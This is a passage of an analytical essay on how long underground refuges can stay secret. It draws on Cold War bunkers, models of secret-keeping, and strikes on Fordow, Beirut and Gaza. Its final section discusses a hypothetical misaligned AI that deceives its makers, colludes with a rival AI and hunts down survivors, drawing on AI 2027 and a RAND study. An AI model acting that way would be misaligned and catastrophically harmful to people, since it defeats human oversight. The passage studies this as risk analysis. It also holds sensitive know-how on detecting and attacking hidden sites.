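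Most people assumed the shelter was for the president, which helped the hotel keep the secret. In 1959 the *Charleston Gazette* wrote to the hotel that it had heard of a bomb shelter for the president. The hotel's vice president replied that he knew nothing about a shelter for the president, which HistoryNet points out was not a lie. The hotel also openly marked its new exhibition hall as a fallout shelter, which gave an innocent explanation to anyone who had heard about a shelter. Bugas told PBS that the amount of concrete was the biggest problem, but the rumours died down once construction ended.

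The FBI investigated everyone who worked on the project, and every worker had to sign a secrecy agreement. But many people who had signed nothing also kept quiet. The hotel was by far the largest employer in the area, and several generations of the same families worked there. A retired teacher told Smithsonian magazine that nobody talked because the bunker "was a way of putting food on the table". During construction, a boy of eight or nine came home and described riding in a fancy new lift at the site. His father, who ran the local airport and had a security clearance, told him to fetch his friends so he could lecture them all on keeping quiet.

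An FBI memo from February 1961, published by CONELRAD (2013), recommended that ordinary members of Congress be told the bunker's location only after they had reported in an emergency and proved their identity. This limited how many people knew the location, but most of the bunker's users could not have gone straight there.

The secret ended with an anonymous tip to Ted Gup. He asked for a room in the wing above the bunker, which guests never did, so the hotel looked into his background. Deseret News' *Hotel executive tried to stop story but government wouldn't help* reports that the hotel's president wanted to take Gup into his confidence, hoping he would drop the story out of patriotism, but the government refused. The Speaker of the House and the president's national security adviser both appealed to the *Washington Post* not to publish. The rival *Washington Times* ran a shorter version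 on 29 May 1992, two days before Gup's article appeared. (Beckstead gives the year as 1993.)

The timing probably had to do with the Soviet Union's collapse the year before. Gup says his sources worked in national security and would never have talked if they had thought the bunker was still useful. The hotel's historian, Robert Conte, understands that the original tipster was a federal employee who objected to the cost, which Conte puts at well over $1 million a year by the late 1980s.

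A refuge could lose its secrecy the same way. After thirty years without a catastrophe, some of the people who knew about it might decide that it was a waste of money and that the public should know. If it cost $1 billion a year, the figure assumed in the break-even calculation, they would have a much stronger argument than the Greenbrier's tipster had.

The Greenbrier's secrecy also would not have protected a refuge from the people most likely to reach it after a collapse. Townspeople knew about the bunker and could have walked to the entrance, while the strangers in distant cities who did not know about it would have had trouble getting there. One local remembers thinking as a child that the bunker was fine for its occupants but that everyone else in the area would be "toast". The planners seem to have expected trouble, since Bugas says the bunker stored riot-control weapons.

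### A workman, some air filters and an unlocked door

The British government planned to run the country after a nuclear attack from 12 underground offices called regional seats of government, or RSGs. In April 1963 a group called the Spies for Peace revealed the locations of several RSGs. Its members belonged to the Committee of 100, a radical wing of the movement against nuclear weapons. Walter (1988), a member of the group, describes how little information they had to work from.

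In February 1963 the group remembered that friends in Reading had once mentioned someone who knew someone who had worked at a secret bunker nearby. Four members drove there on 16 February. Their friends confirmed that the man had installed equipment in a bunker just off the road to London, so the four spent the day searching snowy fields and lanes. By late afternoon they had found RSG-6 in the village of Warren Row, with its air filters, electric cables and radio masts in plain view. The boiler house was unlocked, and so was a door inside it that led down to the offices.

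They took what papers they could find near the entrance and left. A week later they returned at night, picked the lock and spent several hours copying documents and photographing maps. They posted 3,000 copies of their pamphlet to activists, newspapers, politicians and the bunker's listed staff, and the first arrived on 11 April. According to Peace News, the pamphlet included names and telephone numbers.

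The papers in this one bunker gave the locations of all the other RSGs. A country that built several refuges would therefore be wise not to store the locations of the others in any of them, though this would make it harder for survivors to meet.

The group needed only some second-hand gossip, an afternoon's search and an unlocked door to get the information, but the authorities suspected an insider. Press' *PEACE SPIES' PAMPHLET* (1963) repeats a report that the police had received the names of about 200 civilians who had taken part in exercises at the RSGs. Papers Past's *U.K. SECURITY SCARE* repeats another report that suspicion had fallen on a fairly senior member of the Home Secretary's staff. Walter says the pamphlet included a false hint about an insider to encourage this suspicion, and that many people who worked with the RSGs faced unpleasant questioning. Anyone classifying the leak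 by cause at the time would have wrongly blamed a traitor in the government.

### What East Germany knew

West Germany built a government bunker for 3,000 officials near Ahrweiler, south of Bonn, with 17.3 kilometres of tunnels. Stasi Mediathek's *Regierungsbunker im Ahrtal* dates construction to 1960–1972, while a booklet from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's national archive, gives 1962–1971.

By either account, East German intelligence knew a great deal about the bunker long before it was finished. In February 1967 Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign spy service, gave the minister for state security a thick file on it. The file described the tunnels, entrances and nearby roads, and included photographs from July 1962 and July 1964 on which analysts had marked entrances, individual structures and the position of steel masts. It is still unclear who supplied the information.

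The spies made at least one large mistake. Two pages of the file describe a tunnel from the government quarter in Bonn to the bunker, but there is still no evidence that the tunnel existed. They had apparently picked up a rumour circulating in West Germany. For someone planning an attack, though, the entrances mattered more than the tunnel.

East Germany kept its discovery secret. Its ministry banned photocopies of the file and showed it only to a few senior officials. A foreign service usually has good reason to keep such a discovery quiet, because revealing it would warn the other side to move the site or improve its defences. The date a bunker becomes public is therefore only the latest date by which an enemy could have learned of it. The Soviet Union may have found out about the Greenbrier during the 33 years it stayed out of the newspapers.

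### What gives a site away

Digging gives the first signs of a secret underground facility. A spherical cavern 40 metres across has a volume of about 33,500 cubic metres. Rock takes up perhaps 50% more space once broken, so removing it would take about 5,000 truckloads of ten cubic metres each. The Greenbrier's 50,000 tons of concrete would have needed more than 3,000 deliveries at 15 tons a load. The Greenbrier's builders used the excavated soil to extend the local airport, which removed the spoil heap and improved the evacuation route.

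Once a site is finished, it still needs contact with the surface:

- **Air.** Intakes, exhausts and filters have to reach the open, as they did at Warren Row.
- **Power and communications.** Cables, fuel deliveries and masts are hard to explain in an empty field.
- **Heat.** If a reactor's waste heat left through a vent or a stream, it could melt snow or show up on an infrared camera. Pipes deep in the rock would hide it much better.
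- **People.** Staff have to arrive, park, shop and tell their neighbours what they do. Conte became suspicious partly because the television repairmen were contractors, while the hotel's plumbers, cooks and electricians were all employees.

The Greenbrier bunker was easier to hide because a large hotel already had trucks, power lines, kitchens, boilers and visitors from Washington. Even so, Conte told KUNC that he had noticed the large number of bathrooms, most of them for men, and wondered why a three-storey building had taken three years to build.

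Jebari proposes a refuge far from cities, where there would be little ordinary activity to hide it. Its operators would need a good cover story for a road to an apparently empty valley and the 150 people arriving there every year. A working mine, a research station or a remote military base might provide one.

Satellites have made construction harder to hide. In 2021, researchers outside government found fields of new missile silos in the deserts of western China in commercial satellite images. In 1959, someone had to be in West Virginia to see the hole beside the hotel, and a building covered it within three years. Satellite images are now archived, so anyone who heard a rumour about such a site years later could buy pictures of it from before, during and after the work.

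Existing bunkers and mines from before the satellite age are somewhat harder to spot by satellite, because their spoil heaps are old and overgrown. But the sites tend to appear on maps and in building records, and former workers remember them.

### Counting the insiders

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a mathematical model of how long a group can keep a secret, to test conspiracy theories. By the model's estimate, a faked Moon landing would have come out within 3.7 years and a suppressed cure for cancer within 3.2 (Schneier on Security, *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*). Grimes also ran the model against real secrets, including a mass surveillance programme and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated.

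In its simplest form, the idea is that every insider has the same small chance of leaking in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that the secret has come out is then

P = 1 − e^(−λM)

Here λ is the number of leaks per person-year, and M is the total person-years for which people have known the secret. Suppose λ is 4 per million, roughly the rate in Grimes's best case. If 1,000 people know about a site for 30 years, M is 30,000 and the chance of exposure is about 11 per cent.

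Jebari's refuge would do worse despite its smaller population, because former residents still know where it is. After one year 150 people know, after two years 300, and after 30 years 4,500. Adding up the years gives

M = 150 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) ≈ 70,000

and a chance of exposure of about 24 per cent, if nobody dies or forgets. Another 500 builders and suppliers who knew from the start would raise it to 29 per cent.

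| Who knows the location | Person-years after 30 years | Exposed at 4 leaks per million | At 40 per million | At 400 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 permanent residents | 4,500 | 2% | 16% | 83% |
| 1,000 insiders | 30,000 | 11% | 70% | almost certain |
| 150 new draftees a year | 70,000 | 24% | 94% | almost certain |

With rotation, the total grows roughly with the square of the time. At the lowest leak rate, the chance of exposure would rise from 3 per cent after ten years to 53 per cent after fifty. Longer terms of service would reduce this risk. The refuge could also bring residents in without telling them where they were, for example in vehicles without windows. But it would have to take away their phones, and residents would need to know something about the land outside in case they had to farm it one day.

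These percentages depend almost entirely on the leak rate, which is hard to measure, as the Greenbrier shows. If all 3,000 people in the town count as insiders, they kept the secret for about 100,000 person-years before one leak, a rate of 10 leaks per million person-years. If only the 15 or so maintenance staff count, the leak came after about 450 person-years, a rate of more than 2,000 per million. Neither count is right, because the townspeople did not know whom the bunker was for, and the tip apparently came from someone in Washington who belonged to neither group.

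### Objections to the model

Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* accepts that secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them and more time passes, but says that Grimes made a basic mathematical error that undermines his whole model. It is easy to make the mistake of counting only the insiders still alive in such a model. The chance that the secret had already leaked would then fall as insiders died, which is impossible. The version used here avoids this by adding up person-years.

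Grimes also writes in his paper's abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. This is hard to reconcile with a rate of 4 per million, at which 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years. The claim holds only if people leak more often than that, or if even a small chance of exposure counts as failure.

Another problem with the model is that insiders don't act independently or at a constant rate. In White Sulphur Springs, people kept quiet partly because everyone else did, and because the hotel provided their jobs. The leak came after the reason for the bunker had disappeared, so a constant rate averages the risk over thirty safe years and one dangerous one. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is mostly how the secrets got out at Warren Row and in the Chinese deserts.

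The philosopher Kurtis Hagen calls the model seriously flawed. He argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that some people keep secrets for a living, and that organisations can divide up information so that a single leak reveals little. He also points out that a leak often changes nothing, because outsiders can't tell it from a rumour. This fits the Greenbrier well, where rumours of a shelter circulated from 1959 but did no harm until a reporter had photographs and government sources.

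Hagen adds that many conspiracies need only temporary or imperfect secrecy. It may be enough that most people don't believe the story, or that the conspirators can plausibly deny it. A refuge has to stay secret until the catastrophe and then through it, whereas a conspiracy can come to light once it has succeeded. Denials may satisfy the public, but an intelligence service that hears a rumour can send someone to photograph the site.

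### The sites nobody has found

These cases are a biased sample, because historians can study only the secrets that came out. Hagen makes this point about conspiracies in general, and Beckstead notes that the Greenbrier's long concealment suggests there may be other bunkers the public doesn't know about.

Known cases can understate how long facilities stay secret, because they leave out sites that are still hidden. Suppose a government built ten bunkers in 1960, five became public after an average of 20 years, and the other five are still secret. A historian who knew of only the first five would conclude that such secrets last about 20 years, though half of the ten have lasted more than 65. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many sites remain hidden. The known cases also come mainly from countries where newspapers could publish against the government's wishes, so they may be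 a poor guide to how long a dictatorship could hide a site from its own people.

But some sites look more secret than they were, because foreign spies knew about them and kept quiet. If East Germany had survived and kept its files closed, West Germans might still not know how much its spies had learned by 1967. There is no good way to tell whether this effect is larger than that of the missing cases, which make secrecy seem shorter-lived than it was. A refuge's planners could reasonably hope to keep its location out of the newspapers for a few decades, but it would be much riskier to assume that no foreign government knew.

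## Underground sites under attack: Fordow, Beirut and Gaza

Since 2023, enemies have tried to find and destroy underground sites in Iran, Lebanon and Gaza, a test that none of the bunkers described so far has faced. The results differed widely, mainly because the attackers knew far more about some sites than about others.

### The bomb built for Fordow

Iran built the Fordow plant inside a mountain about 60 miles south of Tehran to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that fuels reactors and nuclear weapons. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) gives the plant's estimated depth as 300 feet (about 90 metres), nearly five times that of the Greenbrier bunker.

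Western leaders revealed the Fordow plant in September 2009, while Iran was still building it. That year an American officer who specialised in underground targets began to study it. According to Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025), the transcript of a Pentagon briefing, he and a colleague worked on this one target for more than 15 years, studying the geology, the rock dug from the tunnels, the ventilation and the electrical systems.

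According to *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez 2025), the United States had no weapon that could destroy the Fordow plant, so it worked with industry to develop one, the 30,000-pound GBU-57 bomb. Fordow's depth therefore gave Iran some time, but part of the 15-year delay was political, since the US Air Force had the first of these bombs long before it used them.

On 22 June 2025, American bombers dropped 12 bunker-buster bombs on Fordow, six at each of two ventilation shafts. Iran had capped the shafts with concrete a few days earlier. At each shaft, the first bomb was meant to break the cap and the next four to fall through the opening and explode inside, with the sixth as a spare. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that all 12 hit where intended and that most of the damage came from blast and pressure moving through the open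 tunnels.

According to Janes, the shafts supplied the plant with air and carried away its exhaust. They also gave the bombs a route that avoided much of the rock. Any refuge that draws air from the surface has similar openings.

### Competing damage assessments

CBS News reported that a leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months. The agency had low confidence in this estimate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth countered by citing a CIA statement that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and an Israeli judgement that Fordow could no longer operate. But he conceded that "no one's under there able to assess" the damage, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth* (2025).

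These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Wrecking Fordow could have delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months if the country had enough uranium and equipment elsewhere.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were last inside Fordow on 10 June 2025. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency expected "very significant damage", but its only evidence was satellite images. By 13 November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

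The indirect evidence suggests the plant is out of action. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said damage at Fordow and at Natanz, another enrichment site, stopped enrichment. A CNN review of satellite images, summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*, found no sign of restoration at either site. But a government that wanted to keep enriching uranium in secret would also say it had stopped, and PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reports that the IAEA had seen activity at both sites but couldn't determine its purpose.

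### The uranium at Isfahan

Iran's enriched uranium seems to have survived the attacks better than the machines that produced it. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent typical of weapons. According to Israel National News, diplomats believed that Iran kept much of its enriched uranium in deep tunnels at Isfahan, where the strikes hit the entrances but damage appeared limited. The Arms Control Association also thinks the 60 per cent stock probably survived.

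Iran later buried the three tunnel entrances itself, as Delrue (2026) reports in *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*. Burying the entrances makes sense for uranium, which can stay sealed in for years, but people sealed inside would need air, food and a way to dig themselves out.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA wrote in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could give no information on the stockpile's size or location. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attacks. This is only weak evidence that Iran has successfully hidden the stockpile or the plant, because the IAEA relies on Iranian cooperation and commercial satellite images, and American and Israeli spies may know more.

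Iran has been digging at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. The tunnel entrances have a U-shaped bend, which could stop a missile from flying straight in and would weaken the shock wave from an explosion outside, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* by CSIS, an American research organisation. But the bends are visible in satellite images, so an attacker can plan for them, as the United States did for Fordow's shafts.

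### Nasrallah's headquarters in Beirut

Hassan Nasrallah led Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, for 32 years. On 27 September 2024, Israeli aircraft killed him in an underground headquarters beneath residential buildings in Beirut's southern suburbs (Young 2024). A senior Hezbollah official later confirmed that he died in the group's war operations room, according to ABC News' *Hezbollah leader Nasrallah was killed last year inside the war operations room*.

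The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say that Hezbollah kept its Beirut bunker secret even from many in its inner circles. The IDF's *How Intelligence Led to Nasrallah's Elimination* (2025) credits years of intelligence work with finding it. Israeli aircraft then dropped 83 bombs on it at the same time. Attacking Fordow required a new weapon, but in Beirut a large number of bombs was enough once the Israelis knew where the bunker was.

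The Israeli military also had to know when Nasrallah was there. Arab News' *‘We will reach everyone’* quotes an Israeli official as saying that the military had "real-time information" as well as the older intelligence. Nasrallah and other leaders had gathered for a meeting, and people who travel to meetings and send orders are easier for spies to find. Residents of a refuge could avoid this risk by staying inside and sending no messages, but only if nobody had already learned the location.

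The IDF carried out the attack, so it has reason to praise its own intelligence work and conceal its methods. Its account also doesn't give the bunker's depth, so we can't tell whether a deeper one would have saved him.

### Two years of searching in Gaza

Gaza provides the strongest evidence that people can hide underground from a capable enemy. The territory covers only 365 square kilometres. Israel had known about tunnels there for decades, and in 1995 it had set up a specialist unit to deal with them. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the IDF spent two years searching for its tunnels with ground troops, aircraft, robots and dogs.

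Nobody outside Hamas knows how long the network was, and perhaps nobody inside does either.

| Source | Estimated length |
|---|---|
| Hamas, two years before the war | over 500 km |
| US Army study, 2025 | 560–720 km (350–450 miles) |
| IDF spokesperson, 2026 | 480–970 km (300–600 miles) |

The first figure comes from Reuters' *Inside the tunnels of Gaza*, the second from Andrews (2025), in *Subterranean Operations*, and the third from NBC News' *Inside the Gaza tunnels that Israel says must be destroyed*. Hamas had a motive to exaggerate, but its figure falls near the bottom of the IDF's range. Andrews also reports 5,700 shafts.

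Estimates of how much of Gaza's tunnel network Israel has destroyed are just as uncertain. In January 2024, Israeli and American officials thought 20 to 40 per cent of it was damaged or unusable (Firstpost, *After 114 days of war, 80% of Hamas tunnel network still intact*, 2024). In April 2025, Israeli security sources said Israel had destroyed 25 per cent (The New Arab, *Israel destroys only a quarter of Gaza tunnels in 18 months*, 2025). That October, Israel's defence minister said about 60 per cent of the tunnels still existed (The Media Line, *Why Are 60% of Gaza’s Tunnels Intact, and Can Israel Destroy Them?*, 2025).

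These percentages depend on the network's total length. If Israel had destroyed 200 kilometres, that would be 42 per cent of the IDF's lowest estimate of that length but 21 per cent of its highest. Legal Insurrection's *Israel ‘Racing Against Time’ to Destroy Gaza Terror Tunnels* (2026) says IDF officials once believed they had destroyed about 75 per cent and later lowered the figure to about 25. It also quotes a source who blames a "huge intelligence gap" before the war.

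The buildings above did much worse. By October 2025 the war had destroyed or damaged 76.6 per cent of Gaza's homes, according to a United Nations and European Union assessment reported by SBS.

Many of Hamas's hostages also stayed hidden. Most of those who came home alive were released through negotiations rather than rescued. This is weaker evidence that concealment works than the tunnels are, because Israeli commanders sometimes held back from suspected hiding places for fear that guards would kill the hostages.

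### Why the tunnels were hard to find

Most entrances were inside buildings, out of sight of aircraft and satellites. Andrews explains that Gaza's sandy soil also made seismic and acoustic sensors less effective than in Lebanon, where the tunnels run through rock. Heat cameras worked best on new tunnels and those with working ventilation. The IDF also questioned prisoners and used software to look for patterns in images and sensor data.

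Once soldiers found an entrance, they looked nearby for air vents, solar panels and sources of water and electricity. They could also fill the tunnel with coloured smoke and watch where it came out. The systems that keep people alive underground also help searchers map a site.

Tunnels were sometimes hard to destroy even after they were found. The IDF tried flooding some with seawater, but this failed because of the porous soil, drains and blast doors. Demolition has continued since the ceasefire of October 2025, and troops had destroyed another 26 kilometres in the area under Israeli control by September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF destroyed 26 kilometers of Gaza tunnels east of Yellow Line*. In November, Israel sent tanks beyond that area to destroy one suspected tunnel, as al-Mughrabi (2026) reports in *Israel says it concludes Gaza tank raid*.

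The network was also cheap. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy cites reports that a kilometre of standard tunnel took Hamas a year to dig and cost $275,000. At that price, 560 to 720 kilometres would cost $150 million to $200 million, at most a tenth of Jebari's lower figure for a single refuge. The real total was probably higher, because some tunnels were much larger and deeper than standard.

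### How long a refuge might stay hidden

Two years is a short time for a refuge. Suppose searchers destroy 40 per cent of the remaining sites every two years, roughly the rate that the Israeli defence minister's figure implies. The share left after t years is then

S = 0.6^(t/2)

About 8 per cent of Gaza's tunnels would be left after ten years, and 0.6 per cent after twenty. Eight per cent would still be some 50 kilometres, enough to hide many people, but a single refuge would have only an 8 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

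With ten refuges, the chance that at least one survived would rise to about 55 per cent, if finding one did not help an attacker find the others. That condition is hard to meet, as the papers at Warren Row showed.

The rate is a guess, because searchers may find the easiest sites first and then slow down, or they may improve with practice. Some of the surviving tunnels were in places that Israel knew about but had not reached, so the share that stayed hidden must be lower than the share that survived.

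### Air, power, cooling and exits

An attacker can defeat an occupied site by making it unlivable, without breaking it open. A refuge is therefore easier to defeat than a storeroom at the same depth.

| What fails | Effect on stored uranium | Effect on residents |
|---|---|---|
| Air supply | none | carbon dioxide builds up |
| Power | none | fans, pumps and lamps stop |
| Cooling | none | machinery overheats and has to shut down |
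| Exits | hard to retrieve | nobody can leave or bring in supplies |

If outside air is cut off, how long residents can survive depends mainly on how much air they start with. A cavern 40 metres across with 150 people in it has nearly eight times as much air per person as the Greenbrier had. Carbon dioxide would still pass NASA's limit within two days and reach a dangerous 6 per cent in about three and a half weeks. A refuge with closed life support would not need outside air, but it would need electricity to recycle the air inside.

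An underground site's power supply can be exposed to attack, as it was at Natanz. Early in the June 2025 attacks, Israel destroyed the site's electrical substation, main power building and back-up generators. World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites* reported no sign of a direct hit on the underground hall at that point. Later strikes apparently did hit the underground halls, so it is not known how much damage the loss of power alone caused. Generators would be better protected underground, but they would still have to get rid of their heat.

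A loss of cooling would probably not kill residents directly, since the surrounding rock could absorb their body heat. But a reactor can't run without cooling, so the refuge would lose its electricity and then its air supply.

An attacker can also wait for the people inside to run out of supplies. The Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, Ukraine, had deep tunnels and rooms that the Soviet Union built to protect workers from nuclear attack. In 2022, Ukrainian troops and civilians sheltered there from a Russian force five to eight times the size of the garrison. Andrews writes that shelling and bombing could not break the complex, so the Russians besieged it. The defenders held out for almost three months, then surrendered because they were short of food, water and ammunition. Levi (2026) reports in *Beneath Gaza, Israel's war with Hamas has only begun* that fighters in Gaza also came out of tunnels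 under Rafah starving.

A refuge with ten years of food could survive a much longer siege than the one at Azovstal, as long as the attackers left its air and power alone. The attackers at Azovstal captured the plant without needing to cut off either.

### Limits of the comparison

These attackers all held back in ways another enemy might not. Israel could not flood or blow up every suspected tunnel while hostages might be inside, and it faced legal limits and foreign pressure over civilian deaths. It also had too few soldiers to occupy all of Gaza, and the ceasefire left part of the territory outside its control. The United States bombed Fordow on one night in June 2025 and sent no troops to check the result. An enemy with more time and no concern for hostages, civilians or its own losses would probably have found and destroyed more.

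In other ways, Hamas had advantages that a refuge would lack. Its fighters set booby traps, moved between tunnels and hid among two million people. Even so, Kempinski (2026) reports in *60 km of tunnels, over 550 launch sites* that Israel killed two senior commanders in a command centre under a hospital in Khan Younis. If searchers found a refuge, its 150 residents would have nowhere else to go and little means of fighting back.

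But a refuge could be hidden in a much larger area. Israel knew that the tunnels were somewhere under Gaza, and the Earth's land area is about 400,000 times that of Gaza. Satellite images and construction records would narrow the search, but an enemy without a good lead would still have far more ground to cover than the IDF did.

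## Whether a refuge could survive a hostile AI

The attackers in Iran, Lebanon and Gaza all held back in some ways. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, might not hold back. Could a refuge save anyone if such an AI controlled factories, weapons and records, and had a reason to kill everyone?

### An enemy that learns

A refuge's location and walls can protect people from an asteroid or a virus because neither searches for survivors or changes tactics when a defense holds. A hostile AI could do both. It could work out why an attack had failed and try something else, and it could use what it learned from finding one refuge to find the next. Since one successful attack would be enough, the people inside would have to escape every attempt for as long as the danger lasted.

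Beckstead dismissed refuges as protection against runaway AI in a single sentence, but later writers have described how an AI might hunt for survivors. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the darker ending, an American company's AI secretly works against its makers, becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and makes a deal with its Chinese rival at humanity's expense. The two countries then replace both AIs with a joint successor, which inherits the AIs' aims.

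In mid-2030 the new AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They infect nearly everyone without causing symptoms, until the AI sets them off with a chemical spray and kills most people the same day. Drones then kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines.

The scenario covers these survivors in half a sentence and doesn't explain how the drones find the bunkers or get inside. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as one of many possible futures and compare predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. So it illustrates the objection to refuges but provides no evidence for it.

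Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) quotes an expert who cites *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as accounts of how a rogue AI could cause extinction quite quickly. The book's title implies that people in bunkers would die too.

### Ten refuges over thirty years

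How well refuges would do depends mostly on how fast the AI found them. Suppose it has a chance p each year of finding and destroying any given refuge, and that the fate of one refuge has no effect on the others. With n refuges, the chance that at least one lasts T years is

P = 1 − [1 − (1 − p)^T]^n

The table uses ten refuges and 30 years.

| Yearly chance of losing a given refuge | One refuge lasts 30 years | At least one of ten lasts | Refuges needed for an even chance |
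|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 1% | 560 |
| 10% | 4% | 35% | 16 |
| 5% | 21% | 91% | 3 |
| 2% | 55% | over 99.9% | 1 |

The top row is close to what happened in Gaza, where the Israeli defence minister's figure implies a loss of about 22 per cent of the remaining tunnels each year.

Hiding refuges better does far more good than building more of them. At a yearly risk of 20 per cent, 560 refuges would have an even chance of success and would cost more than $1 trillion at Jebari's lower price of $2 billion each. If the yearly risk were halved, 16 refuges would give the same chance.

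Even the case in the bottom row is less safe than it looks, because one surviving refuge may not be enough. If each refuge holds 150 people and humanity needs the 1,300 founders that Bradshaw and colleagues estimated, at least nine of the ten have to survive. At a failure rate of 2 per cent a year, the chance of that is about 2 per cent. The surviving groups would then have to find each other without the AI noticing.

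The danger might also last much longer than 30 years. At the same 2 per cent, the chance that at least one of the ten refuges survives falls to 76 per cent after a century and to about 2 per cent after three centuries. Nobody knows which row of the table is realistic, and the realistic row would move up over time if the AI improved with practice.

### One customer list

The formula assumes that finding one refuge doesn't help the AI find the rest. That assumption fails if the refuges share a builder, a supplier or a list of addresses. Suppose the total risk to each refuge stays at about 2 per cent a year, but part of it comes from a discovery that exposes all ten at once. If g is the yearly chance of such a discovery, and q is the yearly chance of finding a given refuge by itself, then

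P = (1 − g)^T × (1 − [1 − (1 − q)^T]^n)

| Share of the risk that comes from a shared weakness | At least one of ten lasts 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | over 99.9% |
| A tenth | 94% |
| Half | 74% |
| All | 55% |

In the last row, ten refuges do no better than one. When half the risk is shared, building a hundred refuges instead of ten would make almost no difference, because the first part of the formula doesn't depend on the number of refuges.

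Private shelters already have this weakness. According to Beckstead, Radius Engineering had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, about a third of them around Washington, DC. Anyone who obtained the company's records could presumably find most of them. Vivos had received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by November 2012, so anyone with its files could also identify thousands of people who wanted a shelter and might have found one elsewhere. Refuges with the same control software or door locks could also share a technical fault.

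The safest arrangement might be for several groups in different countries to build refuges without knowing about each other. The groups could not share designs, spare parts or staff, so each refuge would cost more.

### How an AI could find a refuge

A refuge leaves many of the same traces that gave away earlier secret sites, but an AI could check far more of them:

- **Records.** Land sales, building permits and mining surveys show where there are large holes in the ground and who owns them.
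- **Purchases.** Suppliers and banks keep records of orders for air filters, a reactor or hundreds of tonnes of dry food.
- **Satellite images.** Archived pictures could show where the digging took place.
- **Communications.** Under Jebari's yearly draft, 150 phones might go silent near the same place each year. Former residents might also mention the refuge in messages.

An AI could find a refuge by combining records, even if no single record identified it. It could start with everyone who bought large air filters, then keep only the buyers who also owned an old mine and had food delivered there.

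Many of these records are on company networks, so an AI that was good at hacking could read them. A refuge's builders would therefore have to rely on the security of every supplier they had used.

In *AI 2027*, within a few months of starting to advise officials, the AI knows about everything important that happens in the US government. It would therefore know about a government refuge from the planning stage without needing to break into government networks, and might even have helped to design it.

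The Earth's size would protect people less than it seems to. The scenario has 400,000 copies of the AI working together by the end of 2027, about one for every Gaza-sized area of land. By late 2028, factories are making a million robots a month. If a year's output searched all the Earth's land, each robot would cover about 12 square kilometres. These numbers are guesses, but they show how easy a worldwide search could become.

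Efforts to prevent other catastrophes could also make hiding harder. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, calls prevention "Plan A" and survival through resilience, hiding and escape into space "Plan B". He expects almost every version of Plan A to end in a worldwide surveillance system that uses AI. If that AI became the threat, it could use the system to find people in hiding. Turchin also warns that new technology can make simple protective measures obsolete, a serious problem for a refuge that might have to wait a century.

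### Destroying the surface instead

An AI might not need to find the refuges. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases would make the whole Earth too hot for people. Some of these gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The AI would first have to make them without anyone stopping it.

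In *AI 2027*, the AI's ordinary activities have a similar effect. Its factories and solar panels start to cover the prairies and icecaps before the attack, and they transform the Earth's surface within five years after it. People who stayed hidden through this would find no farmland when they came out. They would need to live underground permanently, but no crew has lived in a sealed habitat with its own farm for more than two years.

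### RAND's four conditions

Vermeer and his colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or greenhouse gases, not whether it would try.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They considered disease more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably be deadlier. But the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer calls this the "key limitation", and refuges are meant to provide that isolation.

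According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study lists four things an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. the ability to connect with key computer-controlled physical systems
3. the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. But they could not rule out extinction by disease, and they noted that an AI could combine methods. If it also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres, for example, the disease would not have to be quite so lethal. A refuge the AI had located could become one of the targets.

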